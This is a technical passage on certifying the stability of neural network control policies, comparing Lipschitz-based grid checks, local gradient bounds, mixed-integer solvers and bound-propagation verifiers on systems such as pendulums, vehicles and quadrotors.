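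The samples serve the same purpose as the earlier grid points, but each one is now a measurement. A sample covers at most a disc of radius δ in the plane of states, so covering the pendulum's region, a disc of radius 4, takes at least 6.4 billion samples, whatever actions the user picks. Covering every torque between −20 and 20 as well would take at least 4 × 10¹⁵. By comparison, the paper's data set for an oscillator without a control input has 9 million points. Unless the pendulum's samples are that dense, neither the stated δ nor the bound on the model error holds.

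The samples also have to be almost exact. The pendulum's inequality allows an error of about 0.0009 in the measured acceleration, which can reach several hundred. Zhou and colleagues train on noise-free simulated data, and list noisy measurements and the difficulty of getting enough data as limitations. They also tested the finished Lyapunov functions on the true equations and found them valid in all three examples. This is good evidence for the results, but the method is meant to work without those equations.

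Part of the difficulty is that K_f + K_φ adds the Lipschitz constants of f and φ, although their slopes should nearly cancel in the difference f − φ. The constant of this difference could be much smaller than either. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from samples with extreme value theory, but the estimate is not a proven bound.

### Constants for states nobody has visited

A learner that explores safely needs to know L_f in advance, because the decrease test and the rule for exploratory actions both use it in states where the learner has no measurements.

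Data from the already certified region may give little information about those states. For the vehicle in the table, the rate of change of the heading error contains the term −V cos θ/(1 − d), where V is the speed, θ the heading error and d the distance from the circular path, whose radius is 1. The slope of this term in d is at most V/(1 − d)². It stays below 1.24V within 0.1 of the path, but reaches 25V at d = 0.8, the edge of the region in the example. A learner that measured slopes perfectly, but only within 0.1 of the path, would underestimate the constant by a factor of about 20. The estimate would be better for a pendulum, because gravity's effect on the rod changes most steeply with angle at upright, where learning starts.

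Growing the region in small steps reduces the risk. Suppose the learner knows the vehicle's slopes up to d = 0.5 and wants to certify up to 0.55. The largest slope rises from 4V to 4.94V, so a safety factor of 1.25 would cover the step. But the learner can't know that 1.25 is enough without a limit on how quickly the slope changes, and that limit has to hold between 0.5 and 0.55, where no one has measured yet.

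The equation of motion provides such a limit as long as it stays valid. Once the learner has measured V near the path, the formula gives the slope at every distance, just as a mass measured with the rod upright is the same at 60 degrees. The data then only have to determine a few parameters, and the learner instead assumes that the equation has the right form. Neither B nor K_f has this advantage unless someone derives it from such an equation.

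## Local bounds and direct verification

A layer product or a semidefinite program gives one Lipschitz bound for the whole state space, so the policy's steepest slope determines the allowance everywhere. In the policy with the spike, a slope that occurs only between 0.51 and 0.52 stopped the check from certifying anything beyond the initial set.

With a separate Lipschitz constant for each grid cell, the allowance falls from 0.399 to 0.032 in every cell that contains no part of the spike. Steepness then causes failures only at the grid points 0.50 and 0.52. All the cells from the initial set out to 0.49 pass, so the check certifies every state with |x| < 0.49. The value of v actually falls at every state with 0 < |x| < 0.51, and the two failing cells lie on either side of 0.51, where the system stands still. The earlier proof still applies because it compares each state only with the grid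 point of its own cell, so it needs the policy's constant only inside that cell.

### The slope inside one cell

Interval arithmetic gives a local constant with very little computation. It computes the range of each neuron's weighted sum over the cell as the value at the centre plus or minus the half-width times the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron is on throughout the cell if this range is entirely positive and off throughout if it is entirely negative.

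In the example network, the weighted sums are 4x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. Over the cell with centre (1, 2) and half-width 0.3, the first lies between 0.5 and 3.5 and the second between 0.4 and 1.6. Both neurons therefore stay on, which confirms the exact local constant of 2 in the 1-norm, half the global one.

A cell that crosses a switching boundary is harder to handle because some neurons may be on or off within it, so their slopes can be 0 or 1. Interval arithmetic then gives a range for each entry of the gradient.

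| Centre of the cell | Neurons that may switch | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Bound, 1-norm | Bound, ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | none | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | second | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | both | −2 to 4 | −1 to 2 | 4 | 6 |

The ∞-norm of a step is its largest change in any one variable, so for a network with one output the Lipschitz constant is the sum of the absolute slopes. This norm suits grids because a cubic cell contains exactly the states within one half-width of its centre. With this norm, the factor L_π + 1 in the theorem becomes the larger of L_π and 1.

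The last bound in the table is too high because it adds a slope of 4, which occurs only when the second neuron is off, to a slope of 2, which occurs only when it is on. The steepest activation pattern that occurs has slopes 4 and −1, so the true constant is 5.

### Linear bounds on the gradient

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, avoid much of this error by bounding the gradient with linear functions instead of fixed ranges. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the slopes of the two neurons, each between 0 and 1. The gradient of the example network is then

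g₁ = 4δ₁ − 2δ₂, g₂ = −δ₁ + 2δ₂.

For the cell around (0, 0), g₁ lies between −2 and 4. On that range |g₁| is at most (g₁ + 8)/3, the line through the values of |g₁| at the two end points. Similarly, |g₂| is at most (g₂ + 4)/3. The sum of the absolute slopes is therefore at most (g₁ + g₂)/3 + 4. The second neuron cancels in g₁ + g₂, which leaves 3δ₁. Since δ₁ is at most 1, the bound is 1 + 4 = 5, which equals the true constant.

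In a deeper network, the slope J that arrives at a neuron from the later layers is uncertain, and the neuron multiplies it by a δ between 0 and 1. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, RecurJac, an older method, bounds the product only by that same range, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues bound it between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are half as far apart as the ends of that range. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter, then substitute these bounds layer by layer until only the known weights remain.

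Branch and bound tightens the result further. The method picks a neuron that may switch between on and off, bounds the gradient for each case, and keeps the larger bound. On the cell around (0, 0), even plain interval arithmetic gives 5 with the first neuron on and 4 with it off, so one split removes the error. At each step, the method works on the case with the loosest bound, and a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid upper bound.

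The exact mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis is the baseline. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on networks with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per layer. The table gives the bounds and running times for one cell of radius 0.1 in the ∞-norm.

| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| Exact, mixed-integer | 15.42 (7 s) | 12.32 (382 s) | 18,938 (stopped after 1,000 s) |
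| RecurJac | 15.45 (17 s) | 13.95 (24 s) | 195.16 (42 s) |
| Linear bounds | 16.00 (2 s) | 13.24 (9 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | 15.42 (5 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 30.32 (60 s) |

At depth 2, RecurJac is tighter than the linear bounds without splitting, so the tightest lines for each neuron don't guarantee the tightest final result. At depth 8, the linear bounds are much tighter than RecurJac, which is looser than the plain layer product.

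The size of the cell matters as much as the depth. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer, the exact constant is 15.49 at radius 0.01, and branch and bound finds it in five seconds. At radius 0.05 the exact method takes 404 seconds, while branch and bound takes 14 seconds and gives a bound less than one percent higher. At radius 0.2 the linear bounds give 40.34, which is worse than the layer product of 33.02 that holds everywhere. Branch and bound lowers this to 32.70, only slightly below the layer product. LipSDP returned 27.27 at every radius, but that figure includes a factor of 4 that Shi and colleagues needed to convert its 2-norm result. All of these bounds are valid, so a user can compute several and keep the lowest.

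On a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the layer product averaged 3,257, and branch and bound lowered it to 397 in 52 seconds. The exact method was still at 14,219 after two minutes. Linear bounds also work on image networks with up to six layers, where the layer product reaches tens or hundreds of millions, but Shi and colleagues expect difficulty with much deeper networks. They also note that the method suits the ∞-norm and may be much looser in the 2-norm.

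### Cells, blocks and splitting

Most cells of a fine grid are easy to handle. A straight line crosses at most 2N − 1 cells of an N × N grid, so in a policy with two inputs and 32 first-layer neurons, like the pendulum policy, the first layer can switch inside at most about 6 percent of the cells of a 1048 × 1048 grid. The first layer is linear in the rest, and interval arithmetic will usually detect this.

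Running the full method on each of a million cells, one at a time, would still take more than three weeks at two seconds per cell, the fastest time in the table. With 32 × 32 blocks, computing one constant per block instead of per cell takes about half an hour, and a steep spot raises the allowance only in its own block.

Local constants also make splitting more effective. With a global constant, halving a cell halves the allowance. With local constants the allowance can fall further, because some of the smaller cells no longer contain the boundary. In the example network, the cell around (1, 1) has a constant of 4 in the 1-norm. If we cut it into four, the cell around (0.85, 1.15) lies entirely on the side where both neurons are on, so its constant is 2 and the policy's share of the allowance falls to a quarter of what it was. The other three cells keep the constant 4. The refinement methods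 of Bobiti and Lazar and of Badings and colleagues can use local constants without any other change.

Local constants for the policy leave most of the allowance in place, however tight they are. In the one-dimensional system, even a policy constant of 0 would leave L_Δv at 2.2, although the true constant of the change in v is only 0.6. Bounding the change in v directly, rather than through separate constants, avoids this problem.

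### Searching for a violation with a solver

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, directly verify that a Lyapunov function v decreases under linear dynamics. They give a solver the policy, the dynamics and v as constraints, and use it to find the state in a given set where v falls the least. If v falls there, it falls everywhere in the set, so the check needs no grid or Lipschitz constant.

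Each ReLU neuron needs one variable β that can only be 0 or 1. In the cell around (1, 1), the second neuron's weighted sum s lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The constraints on its output h are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ s + 0.6(1 − β), h ≤ 0.6β.

The constraints force h = s when β = 1 and h = 0 when β = 0, so they describe the ReLU function exactly. Both 0.6s must be true limits on s. If a user wrote 0.3 in the last constraint, the search would exclude every state with s above 0.3, and the solver would miss any violation of the Lyapunov conditions there. A limit that is too small can therefore produce a false certificate, just as a Lipschitz constant that is too low can. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) warn in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that no fixed limit is safe for all Lyapunov networks, because multiplying a valid Lyapunov function by a large number gives another valid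 one. They compute the limits with interval arithmetic.

Schwan and colleagues study policies that imitate model predictive control (MPC). At each step, MPC computes the best sequence of actions over the next N steps and applies only the first. A network that imitates it runs much faster. The MPC problem's optimal cost serves as v. The same program includes the conditions that characterise an optimum, which add one 0–1 variable for each inequality constraint of the MPC problem. The program also has a quadratic objective, which makes it harder to solve than it would be with a linear objective. For a power converter with two state variables, the solver confirmed that the imitating network is stable.

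Their framework can also use a baseline controller that tolerates disturbances. For the same converter, they built one that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the action and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The solver found that the network and the baseline differ by at most 0.073, which is within that tolerance. This proof compares the two policies and doesn't check v.

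Schwan and colleagues still use a Lipschitz constant in one step, to compute a region that is certain to lie inside the stable one. They use the policy's constant L_π to bound the action at distance r from the goal by L_π r, and choose r so that no state or action in the ball of radius r around the goal violates a constraint. With an action limit of 1 and L_π = 4.12, r is at most 0.24. They describe the resulting region as very conservative.

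### The comparison with a Lipschitz-based test

Schwan and colleagues compared their check with a test by Fabiani and Goulart that also covers networks imitating MPC. That test shows that the system converges to a neighbourhood of the goal if the largest error between the network and the baseline is below a threshold. To prove convergence to the goal itself, the error must also be below a smaller threshold, and its Lipschitz constant near the goal must be below a third threshold.

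The system was a double integrator, with a position, a velocity and an action between −1 and 1 that changes the velocity. Schwan and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers and neurons on 1,000 samples of the baseline.

| Condition of the Lipschitz-based test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error, for convergence to a neighbourhood | 0.1673 | met by sufficiently large networks |
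| Largest error, for convergence to the goal | 0.0010 | met by none |
| Lipschitz constant of the error near the goal | 0.0436 | usually exceeded by orders of magnitude |

The direct check proved convergence to the goal for most of the networks, including small ones that had failed even the first condition. It could not prove this for some networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training.

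The third condition makes the test so hard to pass. Near the goal the baseline policy is linear, so the network's gradient must stay within 0.0436 of one fixed gradient throughout that region. If a neuron switches there and the gradient jumps by more than 0.0872, the gradient on at least one side of the switch must violate this bound. Training on sampled actions constrains the network's values but does not directly limit its gradient.

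This comparison covers one system with two state variables and networks trained without the penalty on steep slopes that Badings and colleagues use. Such a penalty might help with the third condition, but the error threshold of 0.0010 would remain. The Lipschitz-based test certifies a specified level set, whereas the theorem behind the direct check guarantees convergence only on some neighbourhood of the goal, whose size the user has to work out separately. The Lipschitz-based test also takes less compute. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a policy can fail the Lipschitz-based test because of its constants even when v decreases.

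### Nonlinear dynamics

The exact constraints require linear or piecewise linear dynamics. Wu and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear dynamics by enclosing f between two linear functions on each box of states. In general they build these from a Lipschitz constant λ of the dynamics in the ∞-norm. The upper function is the value of f at the box's lowest corner plus λ times the sum of the distances from that corner along each axis, and the lower function subtracts the same term.

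These bounds are wide. For sin ψ with ψ between 0.5 and 0.6, λ is 1 and the two lines are 0.2 apart at the far end. The sine is concave there, so the chord between its end points is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. With the tangent at 0.55, the chord and tangent are only about 0.0007 apart. Halving the width of the box halves the gap from λ but cuts the gap between chord and tangent to a quarter. Wu and colleagues use the function's shape this way in all four of their experiments, so the Lipschitz version is a fallback for dynamics whose shape the user doesn't know.

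The solver then looks for a state where v does not fall by at least a fixed amount, allowing any next state between the two linear functions. If it finds none, the true system has none either. If it finds one, the program evaluates the real dynamics at that state. If v still does not fall enough, the state becomes training data. Otherwise, the box was too large, and the program splits it.

The policy's constant also survives in their theorem on level sets. They exclude a ball of radius ε around the goal from the check, and must rule out that a state inside it jumps out of the checked region, which extends to γ in every direction. Their condition is

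γ ≥ L_f (L_π + 1) ε.

In the cartpole experiment, where a cart balances a pole, ε is 0.1 and γ is 1. The initial linear policy has L_π = 48.5 in the ∞-norm, and L_f is at least 1.59, so the condition requires a γ of at least 7.9. The split form from the grid arithmetic requires only about 0.4, so the state does stay inside under the initial policy. Wu and colleagues don't report constants for the trained policies, so anyone who relies on their certificates should check this condition separately.

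Learning and verification together took about 8 seconds for a pendulum and 10 to 14 seconds for a vehicle following a path. Cartpole, which has four state variables, took about an hour, and a planar drone with six state variables took 13 hours. When Wu and colleagues replaced the mixed-integer solver with dReal, a solver for general nonlinear formulas, the cartpole run did not finish in two hours, nor the drone run in 24.

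In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that the program had skipped part of the region when it certified the drone, and they report that the corrected version failed to verify the drone. The method has therefore certified only systems with up to four state variables. The original check proved nothing about the boxes it skipped, and the error did not involve a Lipschitz constant.

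### Bounding the change in v over whole boxes

Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that applies the linear bounds to the change in v instead of the gradient. In the one-dimensional system, a single box can cover the states from 0.1 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts 1.2x between 0.12 and 1.2 and the action between −0.8 and −0.08, so its upper bound on the next state is 1.12 and the check fails. Linear bounds keep both quantities as functions of x, so the next state is 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x and the change in v is −0.6x, which is at most −0.06 in the box. One box is enough, whereas the grid check with L_Δv = 3.16 needs 24 points for the same states.

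Bounding the change in v directly also preserves the cancellation between its values at the current and next states. For the slow system with next state (1 − ε)x, the change is −εx, and two boxes, one on each side of the goal, cover what took 1,990 grid points at ε = 0.01. In the policy with the spike, the spike's neurons are all off below 0.50 and all on above 0.52, where their slopes sum to zero, so the bounds are exact in both regions. Only the states between 0.50 and 0.52 need splitting, though no amount of splitting certifies 0.51.

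For each box, the verifier computes lower bounds on how much v decreases and on v − c, where c is the level. The box passes if v decreases by at least a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the region, or if v is at least c throughout the box, which puts the box outside the level set. Otherwise the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and checks those, processing many boxes in parallel on a GPU. Bisection then finds the largest c for which every box passes.

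Earlier solver-based methods, including that of Wu and colleagues, required v to fall throughout the region and then looked for a level set inside it. Yang and colleagues could not train a network that met this stricter requirement for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, because a simple gradient search kept finding violations. Their own condition also certifies a larger region. In their example, the system is x + 0.1u with the policy u = −x, the two state variables lie between −1 and 1, and v is the squared distance from the goal. The new condition certifies the whole square, which is 27 percent larger than the disc of radius 1 that the earlier methods certify.

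Verification is still hardest at the goal. In one dimension, the linear bounds can reach the goal because the decrease of 0.6x shrinks in proportion to v, with no fixed allowance left over. With more state variables, ReLU neurons can switch along slanted lines through the goal, which cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to prioritize cuts through the goal.

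| System | Variables in the check | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum that measures only its angle | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the last two systems the policy doesn't receive the state as input, so a second network estimates it, and the estimation errors count as extra variables. On the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, the verifier took 129 seconds on cartpole, while the mixed-integer solver took 448, but the verifier was slightly slower on the pendulum.

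Lipschitz constants no longer appear in this proof, but they still affect whether it succeeds. Networks with larger constants need more splitting, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty on the weights during training, which lowers the constants indirectly. During training they use the gradient search to look for violations, and they run the verifier only once, at the end. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses branch and bound during training.

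### Limits on size, and the need for a model

When boxes are split, their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does. Yang and colleagues need far fewer boxes than a grid needs points, but they still name the number of state variables as the main obstacle, and their largest case has eight.

Network size is the first obstacle for mixed-integer methods. Schwan and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons. They point out that the number of binary variables doesn't depend on the state dimension, which is true for a fixed number of constraints. But in their double integrator, each state variable can add 20 binary variables, because it has a lower and an upper limit at each of ten steps.

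All three direct methods need a formula for the dynamics, so none can start from measurements alone. Schwan and colleagues use a matrix, Wu and colleagues need a function they can enclose on each box, and Yang and colleagues pass the formula to the verifier as part of the network. If the formula is only a model, the true next state may differ from the predicted one, and the check must allow for this with a margin of L_v times the largest model error in the box. In the one-dimensional system with βσ = 0.1, the change in v is at most −0.6|x| + 0.1, so the check passes only for |x| above 0.167.

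Verifying the box also requires a bound on σ at every state in it, whereas the grid test evaluates σ only at the grid points. For a Gaussian process, both the prediction and σ depend on every measurement, so the formula the verifier has to enclose grows with the data. A neural network model is easier to enclose, but bounding its error between samples again requires the constants K_f and K_φ of Zhou and colleagues.
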